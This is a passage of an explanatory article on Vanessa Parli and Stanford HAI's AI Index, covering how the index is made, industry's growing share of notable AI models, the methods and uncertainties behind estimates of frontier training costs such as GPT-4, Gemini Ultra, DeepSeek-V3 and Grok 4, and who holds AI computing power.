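# Vanessa Parli and the AI Index on industry dominance, training costs and concentration in frontier AI

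## Who is Vanessa Parli, and what does the AI Index measure?

Vanessa Parli is Managing Director of Programs and External Engagement at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), founded in 2019. She also sits on the steering committee of the AI Index, HAI's yearly collection of statistics on artificial intelligence. The index covers who builds AI systems, how well the systems perform, who invests in them, which laws governments pass about them and what the public thinks. Each edition mostly describes the previous year, so the 2024 report is largely about 2023.

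The 2024 and 2025 AI Index reports found that companies had far outpaced universities in building leading AI systems, and that building one had become very expensive. Using a finished system, however, had become much cheaper. Freely downloadable systems had nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and Chinese systems with the best American ones. The rising costs and the retreat of universities suggest that the field is closing to all but a few rich firms, while cheaper use and the shrinking gaps suggest that it is opening. Both can be true because the cost of building a system is separate from the cost of using one.

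### Parli's part in the index

Before joining Stanford, Parli worked as a management consultant, applying statistics and machine learning for government agencies, biotech firms and nonprofits. Stanford HAI's biography gives Parli's title as "Director of Research", which journalists also used in April 2025, but its *People of AI Index*, a list of everyone behind the report, names Parli as managing director. The list is the better guide to Parli's current title because it includes a change of co-chair made after the 2026 report, so it must date from after April 2026.

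As director, Parli ran HAI's grant programmes, research meetings, student groups and "state of AI" reports. Her newer post is more outward-facing. Sektor 3.0's speaker biography, *Vanessa Parli*, lists its responsibilities as HAI's research partnerships with industry, executive education, policy engagement and the AI Index.

Parli is not on the steering committee listed in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), but she was a member by November 2024 and remains one. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists her fifth of 23 authors, ahead of committee colleagues whose names follow in roughly alphabetical order. Her position probably reflects a larger share of the work. She is one of five people whom HAI credits as contributors to the introduction and all nine chapters. Parli is therefore a central member of a large team, but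 the findings are not hers personally.

### How HAI makes the report

The idea for the index came from the One Hundred Year Study on AI, another Stanford project. The first report appeared in 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. A small staff at Stanford manages the work. Nestor Maslej edited the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Sha Sajadieh edited the 2026 one, with Loredana Fattorini as research manager and a handful of affiliated researchers and students. Sajadieh's Stanford HAI profile describes her as managing the report's direction "alongside" the steering committee. For the 2026 edition, the committee had 18 members from universities, companies and research organisations.

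For most of this work, HAI's staff collect figures from other organisations, check and arrange them, and draw the charts. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, supplies survey results on how companies use AI, and the software platform GitHub and the job network LinkedIn also provide data. The AI Index team also does some of the counting itself. According to a table of sources in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper behind HAI's ranking of countries, the team counts the AI laws that countries have passed and the mentions of AI in their legislatures, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology provides the numbers of AI publications and citations.

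The index takes its counts of leading models built by companies and universities from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. No official register of models exists, so Epoch AI's staff select "notable models" by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or drew many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. The 2026 edition uses a copy of the database dated 22 April 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the total for a given year can change from one edition to the next, and a difference between figures in the 2024 and 2026 editions may partly reflect revisions to the list.

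The training cost estimates, which HAI first published in 2023, have the same basis. Developers rarely disclose what they spent, but outsiders can often estimate how much computing a model needed. Epoch AI does this from the hardware used and the size of the model and its training data or, when those are unknown, from the model's test scores. Any error in the computing estimate carries over into the cost estimate.

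### The terms behind the figures

An AI model, as the index uses the term, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. To train a model, developers run it on huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Text is divided into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. According to Stanford HAI, the leading models of the early 2020s were trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days.

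Inference is the use of a trained model, such as to answer a question or summarise a document. Developers usually charge for it per million tokens. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, and for inference each time the model produces an answer. A steep fall in the price of inference is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer could afford to train a rival model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, although some licences forbid commercial use or set other conditions. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website or an API, a connection that lets other programs send it requests. An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model can use and modify it but cannot retrace how its developer made it. Of the 102 notable models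 of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by access, 81 came without their training code, and only 4 had open-source training code.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Many notable models are far from the frontier. Epoch AI's database includes the original transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, for its historical importance, and it cost roughly $900 to train. HAI sometimes conflates the two terms. In the first main takeaway of its 2026 report, it credits industry with over 90% of "notable frontier models", but the chapter behind that figure counts notable models of every kind. The distinction matters because a count gives a small specialised model the same weight as the most powerful system. A university could train a notable model without being able to afford a frontier one, so industry's share of all notable models may understate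 its dominance at the frontier.

The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. In November 2024 HAI launched a new version of its Global Vibrancy Tool, which ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators. It placed the United States far ahead of China. ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking* quoted Ray Perrault, then director of the steering committee, as saying that the gap was "actually widening". Perrault was talking about investment and the founding of companies. Five months later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) described Chinese models closing in on American ones in test scores. The two statements are compatible, since investment and company founding need not move with test scores.

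The tool lets users decide how much each indicator counts. When it launched, Parli explained in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that people have "different perspectives on what defines a country's AI standing". She also hoped the tool would push countries to collect better data.

### Parli's public statements

The public record of Parli's views is short, and little of it concerns the subjects for which people most often cite the index. Parli is the only person quoted in *Inside The New AI Index*, an article Maslej wrote for Stanford HAI's website in April 2024. Parli discusses models that handle several kinds of data, for instance by taking in text and producing audio, and the prospect of combining language models with robots. The article also gives the report's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini $191 million, but Maslej states these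 figures, not Parli.

Tech Brew and Wired published interviews with Parli on 7 April 2025, when that year's report was released. In Tech Brew's *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford’s AI Index report*, she discussed the pace of progress, the trustworthiness of AI tests, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and AI's use in science. Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Industry, Innovation* gives a one-line summary of her comments to Wired, which were that academic research in AI was flourishing and its quality was rising.

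Parli was the keynote speaker at an event at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute on 17 July 2025, according to the invitation (USC ISI, *AI Index*), and she also moderated the panel. Lee's *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel* gives highlights of the discussion, in which Parli asked the questions and the panelists answered. One of them, Perrault, said that systems which cannot reason are "not even close" to human-level general intelligence. Other people did much of the public explaining of the 2026 edition. Sajadieh gave HAI's presentation in May 2026 (Stanford HAI, *Inside the 2026 AI Index Report*, 2026), and Ballon interviewed the committee's chair, Yolanda Gil (*AI in 2026*, 2026).

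In HAI's articles, the Tech Brew interview and the panel highlights, Parli does not discuss training costs or say that universities have stopped competing because they cannot afford to. If anything, HAI's summary of the Wired interview emphasizes what is going well in academia. This is consistent with the report, since universities can publish more and better research while building almost none of the leading models. But the figures on costs and industry's dominance come from the AI Index and need to be supported by its data rather than by Parli's authority.

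### Independence

Some people who oversee the index work for companies it measures. For both the 2025 and the 2026 report, the steering committee included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Two other members held positions at Salesforce and AI21 Labs, which also develop AI models. Clark co-chaired the committee from 2019 to 2024. According to Stanford HAI, he now has emeritus status, Manyika remains a member, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research arm, has become a co-chair. These companies have a stake in the results. The 2026 report lists Google as the largest producer of notable models since 2014 and ranks an Anthropic model first on performance in March 2026.

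HAI also has wider ties to the industry. The project's home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, carries an appeal for gifts and describes the institute as relying on philanthropy. Companies can join a corporate membership program, whose brochure, Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, includes praise from Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google's AI research. Parli's job covers both industry partnerships and the AI Index, so she manages relations with companies as well as a report that ranks some of them.

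None of this is evidence that a company has altered a figure. HAI calls the index an independent initiative, and the best support for that claim is how the staff work. Charts name their outside sources, and HAI puts the public data behind them online. Anyone who doubts the number of models credited to Google can recount them in Epoch AI's database. The 2026 report also lists Anthropic and Google, which both have seats on the committee, along with OpenAI, among the developers that no longer disclose basic facts about their most resource-intensive models.

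Open data helps readers check the AI Index's figures, but is less help in checking how the committee and staff choose which measures to include and which findings to put first. A phrase like "notable frontier models" can also mislead even when all the figures it describes are correct. Company secrecy is probably a bigger weakness. When developers withhold a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of the training run, Epoch AI has to estimate, and changing the committee or publishing the spreadsheet would not supply the missing facts.

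## Have companies displaced universities as builders of leading models?

Companies overtook universities as builders of leading models around 2014, and since 2024 the AI Index has credited them with about 90% of notable models. The shift is well established, but the 90% figure is less certain because it depends on which models Epoch AI lists and how soon it finds them.

### The counts from 2022 to 2025

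Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* listed 32 significant models from industry and 3 from academia for 2022. For 2023, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* listed 51 from industry and 15 from academia, plus a record 21 that companies and universities built together. HAI noted that the gap had narrowed slightly, but it soon widened again. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* listed no purely academic models for 2024, and the *AI Index Report 2026* listed one for 2025.

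| Models released in | Industry | Academia | Joint | Other | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (2024 edition) | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 | 89 | 57% |
| 2024 (2025 edition) | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 61 | 90% |
| 2025 (2026 edition) | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 95 | 92% |

Companies also led in a separate list of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Stanford HAI used Ecosystem Graphs, a community database run from Stanford, to count these models. Of 149 released in 2023, 108 came from industry and 28 from academia. Google alone released 18, while the most productive university, UC Berkeley, released 3. Epoch AI does not compile this list, so its choices of which models to include cannot be the only reason that companies lead.

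Academia leads until 2014 in a series that starts in 2003. The date of the crossover could be off by a year or two, because the list has only about 30 models for 2014 and Epoch AI describes its coverage of 2010 to 2018 as less thorough than that of later years. HAI says the change happened because leading models came to need data, computing power and money that universities do not have.

### The companies with the most models

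A few companies account for much of industry's total. In 2025 OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, according to Stanford HAI. Together that is 42 of 95, or 44%. With Anthropic's 7 and xAI's 5, five companies made more than half. The top three had a smaller share of the 2024 models, at most a third. (The 2025 edition is inconsistent here: its chart credits Google with 7 models and Alibaba with 6, its text with 6 and 4.)

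These figures count releases and do not measure how strong the models are. Epoch AI usually lists only the largest version in a family of models, but it adds others that are notable in their own right, so a company with many separate products gets a higher count. Rankings also change quickly. Meta has produced more notable models since 2014 than any company except Google, but it produced only three in 2025.

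The same chart shows that universities still help build models. It credits Tsinghua University with four models in 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, although only one model that year counts as purely academic. The rest were collaborations, and the sector counts can omit a university's part in those. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in 2024, a model counts as joint only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a model with a quarter of its authors at universities and the rest at a company counts as industry's.

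### How Epoch AI's rules affect the result

Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- its paper has more than 5,000 citations
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- it has more than a million monthly users
- it was the best model at a task of genuine interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
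- it has comparable historical significance
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be just as notable for some other reason.

The cost and use criteria favour companies, because few universities can spend enough on one model to qualify or serve a million users a month. An expensive model counts as notable even if it breaks no record, so when companies spend more, their share of notable models rises almost automatically.

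The cost test is fairly new. The older guide does not include it and sets the citation threshold at only 1,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not show when either rule changed, and the data description on its website still gives the lower citation figure. The new rules cannot have created industry's lead, because companies were already far ahead in the counts for 2022 and 2023, which HAI drew from data collected before the guide's last edit. The new rules may explain part of the jump to 90% in 2024.

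Citations pose a different problem because they take years to build up. HAI cautioned that its count of zero notable academic models for 2024 meant that Epoch AI had not identified any, and that papers introducing important designs may become prominent only years later. This delay matters most for ideas whose value is not obvious at first. A university model that sets a record on a recognised benchmark can qualify at once, without any citations, if Epoch AI's staff notice it. They try to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others, and their coverage is weaker in specialised fields such as audio.

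Later editions show how much the list changes. The totals below come from HAI's charts of how developers released their models.

| Models released in | Total in 2025 edition | Total in 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

The total for 2024 grew by 37 models in about a year. In 2025, HAI had reported that the number of new notable models fell from 105 to 61, and suggested causes such as larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. The revised totals reduce that fall from 42% to 18%. Epoch AI also removes models, and the total for 2018 dropped by 14, perhaps because some older papers had passed 1,000 citations but not 5,000.

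Late additions would not reverse the finding about universities, even if all 37 models added for 2024 were academic and the original 55 industry models stayed on the list. Industry would still have 56% of the total and academia 38%. That assumption is extreme, and changes to the 2023 list suggest that the true effect is much smaller. Industry had 57% of the 89 models that HAI first counted for 2023, and 60% of the 105 on the list by the 2025 edition, so roughly three-quarters of the net additions were industry's. Universities may still gain ground as citations accumulate over several years, but one more year of data did not help them.

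Industry's lead is therefore real, and its share in 2024 was probably at least 90% unless Epoch AI has overlooked a good deal of academic work. The jump from 60% is harder to trust because Epoch's list and rules were both changing.

### Academic research and company secrecy

Universities still lead in highly cited research. Stanford HAI credited universities alone with 42 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, up from 27 in 2022. Companies alone had 7, down from 19, and collaborations between the two had 25, down from 35. In 2024, companies alone had 6 of the top 100, by Stanford HAI's count.

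These numbers fit Parli's comment to Wired, as Stanford HAI summarised it, that academic research was flourishing. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the list has a fixed length and universities gain places whenever companies publish less. HAI makes this connection itself, noting that many company labs now publish less often or give fewer details.

For about a decade, technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that after the release of ChatGPT, leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers. Universities already cannot afford to train the largest models, and now they can no longer learn from company papers how others do it.

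Developers also withhold the training code (the software that turns data into a finished model) for most notable models. In 2020, about as many came with open-source training code as with none. For 2025, Stanford HAI found that developers had withheld the code for 80 of 95 models, or 84%. These figures come from a copy of Epoch AI's database dated 12 February 2026, and counts from other copies can differ slightly. The share for 2024 was 61% in the 2025 edition, but Epoch AI has since added so many models for that year that the size of the increase from 2024 to 2025 is unclear.

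Parli told Tech Brew in April 2025 that AI companies were essentially "grading their own homework", because no outside organisation vetted their claims about their models' performance. She was talking about test results rather than training code, but outsiders have less to go on when they judge a model's scores if they cannot see how the company built it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) reported on another study, which found that the industry was withholding key information.

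### Computing power and public investment

After the 2023 edition, Ray Perrault told IEEE Spectrum that a big question was whether universities would get the resources to build their own large models, rather than "tinker with models from the ...". HAI addressed this question in a December 2024 policy brief, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), which Parli did not co-write. The brief states that no university in the world can build a frontier system on a par with industry's, and it puts companies' computing power at more than 1,000 times that of universities.

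To support the comparison, the brief cites purchases of the H100, then the best chip for training AI. Harvard bought 384 of them in 2023. In 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced it would buy 600, and Princeton 300. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Most academics with any access to such chips had between one and eight.

Meta's order was more than 1,100 times the size of Princeton's, but it was for the whole company rather than one model. xAI trained a version of its Grok model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 170 times as many as Texas planned to buy. Even at the lower ratio, a university could not train a comparable model in a reasonable time.

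The brief's figures on money and people are less carefully matched. It compares $340 billion of worldwide industry investment in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to academic AI research. It also compares the average pay of American computer science professors, $113,000, with total compensation of $335,000 for research scientists at companies such as Meta. The career figures are better evidence. New AI PhDs were equally likely to enter academia and industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry.

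Klyman and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **More public money.** Governments would pay for computers and data that many universities could share. The authors praise the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, and call for Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act to expand this kind of support.
- **Larger research teams.** Universities would bring many disciplines together on one project, as physicists do at the CERN laboratory, and change their rules on credit and tenure to reward shared work.
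- **New institutions.** Governments would back academic research organisations modelled on the US national laboratories.

The case for sharing computers is strong, though HAI has an interest here because its university could receive some of the money. In Switzerland, for example, the National Supercomputing Centre has more than 10,000 H100s available to academics. That is many times more than Harvard, Texas and Princeton bought combined, but only a tenth of xAI's cluster. Stanford also has a research computer, Marlowe, which is listed among the research resources on HAI's website. A machine for one campus can help its researchers study and adapt models, but it would have to be far larger than the purchases in the brief to train a frontier model.

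Better methods can make up for some of the shortage of chips. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Its developers removed duplicates and poor material from the training data, and it matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. The institute is not a university, and several benchmarks don't cover everything frontier models can do, but a university team can also select data carefully.

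## What does it cost to train a frontier model, and how is that known?

The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about $490 million worth of computing, compared with less than $1,000 for the original transformer in 2017. Most such figures are estimates by outsiders, and two reasonable methods can produce costs for the same model that differ by a factor of two or more.

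### The AI Index estimates

Stanford HAI's 2024 and 2025 reports estimated the cost of the computing for each model's final training run, adjusted for inflation. This selection combines estimates from both.

| Model | Developer | Year | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | $930 | $670 |
| RoBERTa Large | Meta | 2019 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.3 million | $4 million |
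| PaLM | Google | 2022 | $12.4 million | $12 million |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 2023 | $3.9 million | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $78 million | $79 million |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 2023 | $191 million | $192 million |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2024 | – | $41 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 2024 | – | $107 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | – | $170 million |

GPT-4 cost about 18 times as much to train as GPT-3, but training costs vary widely even among well-known models from the same year. Meta trained Llama 2 70B for about a twentieth of what GPT-4 cost.

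None of the 2024 models in the table cost more than Gemini Ultra, but this may be only because the most expensive runs of 2024 are missing. For the 2024 report, Epoch AI found enough information to estimate the cost of 48 of 138 large models. A year later, Stanford HAI described Llama 3.1 405B as one of the few new models whose cost it could estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

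### How the estimate works

The basic sum is short:

cost = number of chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's researchers collected old price lists from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They used the discounted rate for customers who commit to three years, because large buyers rarely pay the full listed price. If they had no price for a chip, they used the nearest substitute, such as the same chip from another provider.

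Chips and hours are harder to find. When a developer does not report them, researchers can start from the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this version:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Denain and Wu assume a range of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. On Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and 19 million at 15%. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $16 million or $37 million. Because of this spread, Epoch AI prefers in its *Estimation* guide to count operations from a model's size and training data, where the developer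 has published them, rather than infer them from hardware.

OpenAI has not said how many chips it used for GPT-4. The training time is better known, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts it at 90 to 100 days. If training took 95 days, or 2,280 hours, HAI's $78 million would pay for about 23,000 chips at $1.50 an hour each. The same chips would cost $52 million at $1 an hour and $105 million at $2. The chip count is only an illustration, but for any count, a rental price a third higher raises the cost by a third.

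Epoch AI has published a range for every input in its estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days costs about $350 million. Changing only the hourly price lowers that to $260 million or raises it to $520 million. The estimate ranges from $130 million with all three inputs at their low ends to nearly $1.2 billion with all three at their high ends, though neither extreme is likely. Epoch AI separately estimated that the main phase of GPT-4.5's training cost around $200 million.

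### Owning the chips

Most frontier developers own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies, rather than renting at public prices. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the hardware's purchase price and counted only the value it lost during each model's training run, plus electricity. The study has close ties to the AI Index, which funded it with a grant, and Maslej and Fattorini are among its authors.

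Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million and assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. At that rate, hardware loses about 8% of its starting value during a 95-day training run. If OpenAI's chips were one to two years old when training began, the loss would be $35 million to $49 million. Cottier and colleagues' own estimate, which includes electricity, is $40 million, about half of HAI's.

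Training Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the ownership method and $191 million by the rental method, more than six times as much. Google trained it on TPUs, which it designs but does not sell. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about $5,000, far less than a comparable chip would cost on the market. Gemini Ultra is more than twice as expensive as GPT-4 in HAI's chart, but cheaper than GPT-4 by the ownership method. HAI's record figure for 2023 therefore depends on pricing the TPUs as if Google had rented them.

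Neither method is clearly more accurate for a single model. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 for researchers, implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the rental method gives $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. The ownership method came closer for BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, whose final run probably cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues say the true cost of a model trained on ordinary AI chips could be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. For GPT-4, that range is $12 million to $160 million.

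The growth rate is more certain than the cost of any one model, because an error that affects every model in the same way cancels out. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute when released. From 2016, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the ownership method, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and 2.5 a year by the rental method. At these rates, costs double about every nine months. If the trend held, the most expensive publicly announced training run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

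On average, chips make up 44% of the ownership cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network that links them 17% and electricity 9%. A newcomer who had to buy the hardware would pay the full $800 million, even if one training run used up little of its value.

### Staff, experiments and failed runs

The estimates so far cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments brought total computing to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost to $90 million. Across the four models, research staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, and hardware for 47% to 64%. Those proportions imply a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4, excluding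 the cost of acquiring training data and of the data centre building.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. This does not necessarily contradict HAI's estimate of $78 million, because Altman did not say what his figure included. It could cover only the final run, at a somewhat higher rental price than HAI assumed, or the whole project. A forum post, *Report on frontier model training*, puts the total at half a billion dollars. That estimate is based partly on a leak that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022, but some of that money presumably went to other work.

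| What the figure counts | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Chip rental for the final run | $78–79 million | Stanford HAI |
| Not specified | Over $100 million | Sam Altman |
| Hardware, electricity and staff for the whole project | About $140–190 million | Calculated from Cottier and colleagues |
| Total cost, judged from company spending | $500 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
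| Buying the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

Later evidence suggests that final training runs are a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of OpenAI's investor documents that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The final runs of the models it released accounted for about $500 million of that, and the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

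Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with estimates for the models each company had released.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and training | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

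These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video model Hailuo, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, all three companies spent at least four times as much on research and training combined as on final training runs, which is at or above the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The comparison is not exact, since company totals include research that never led to a model, but a frontier model budget based on the AI Index's figures would probably be far too low.

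### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 for under $6 million. HAI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, trained a few months earlier, cost about 30 times as much. DeepSeek's reported cost was the most serious challenge to the idea that a competitive model needs a huge budget.

DeepSeek used the same calculation as the AI Index. In its technical report, it multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. HAI noted in its 2025 report that critics put the true cost of development much higher once they added salaries, research and hardware purchases. It linked to a news story reporting that DeepSeek's hardware spending could be as high as $500 million.

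The criticism is right about the total cost, but it applies equally to HAI's figure for GPT-4. The $6 million for DeepSeek's final run should be compared with GPT-4's $79 million, and the $500 million with the $800 million that GPT-4's hardware cost. By the first comparison, DeepSeek's final run was still very cheap.

DeepSeek's figure looks less extraordinary next to the costs of some other models. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". DeepSeek also came later, and a company behind the frontier can save money by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' answers or skipping ideas that have already failed. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in how companies divide their spending. MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not, and three companies were too few to settle the question.

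In an April 2025 interview with Tech Brew, Parli said of DeepSeek that "scarcity drives innovation". US export rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. That gave DeepSeek good reason to look for savings. Parli's remark explains this motive but is not evidence that DeepSeek's figures are accurate. Scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet fairly cheaply without facing any export limits.

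DeepSeek-V3 showed that a developer could get good results with much less computing than the largest training runs use. Those runs kept growing, so DeepSeek-V3 did not break the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured in the models that use the most computing.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report has no section on training costs, although the 2024 and 2025 editions both had one. The report's fifteen main takeaways don't mention training costs either. HAI still charts training compute and carbon emissions. The leading developers' secrecy probably explains some of the omission, but HAI had enough information on Grok 4 to estimate its emissions, and Epoch AI had enough to estimate its training cost.

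Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to $490 million at about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the falling value of the hardware and the price of electricity, gave the same result. Because both calculations use the same number of hours, their agreement supports only the price per hour. Epoch AI derived the number of hours largely from xAI's public statements, which it calls vague. The resulting uncertainty also shows in the estimates of Grok 4's carbon dioxide emissions, which are 72,816 tons from HAI and about 154,000 from Epoch AI.

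Grok 4 fits the earlier trend. Its cost implies that training costs have grown since GPT-4 by a factor of about 2.2 a year by the rental method and 2.9 by the ownership method. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's ownership estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the highest had risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to roughly $400 million. So no run with a public estimate had reached $1 billion by then, despite Amodei's statement two years earlier. Developers may well have passed that mark without disclosing it.

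The size of the final training run has also become a poorer guide to a model's quality. GPT-5 was trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5. From late 2024, developers learned to get much more out of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them cut the computing power used in the main stage about tenfold for the same performance.

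Total spending has kept rising. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $400 million across all of Anthropic's models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

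### Who holds the computing power

Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to HAI's 2026 report. Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest, and China's Huawei had a small but growing share. The total was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s.

Google's position has since strengthened. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which makes them with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. Huawei is much further behind. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

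The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia's rivals design, so competition among designers does little to spread out manufacturing. TSMC began production at an expanded US site in 2025, but HAI still describes the world's supply as dependent on that one company. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron lead in the fast memory that the chips need.

Chip use is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

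| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 36% of HAI's world total. Most AI chips were therefore used by others, such as cloud customers or other parts of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even the biggest spenders on training therefore depend on a few suppliers, some of which are also competitors. SpaceX now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

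## Has cheaper use and closer competition opened up the frontier?

Cheaper use has given many more people access to capable AI, and open-weight models now match the best closed models of a few months earlier. But the most advanced models still come from a few companies. These companies compete closely, though the AI Index's measures of how closely are weaker than its headlines suggest.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

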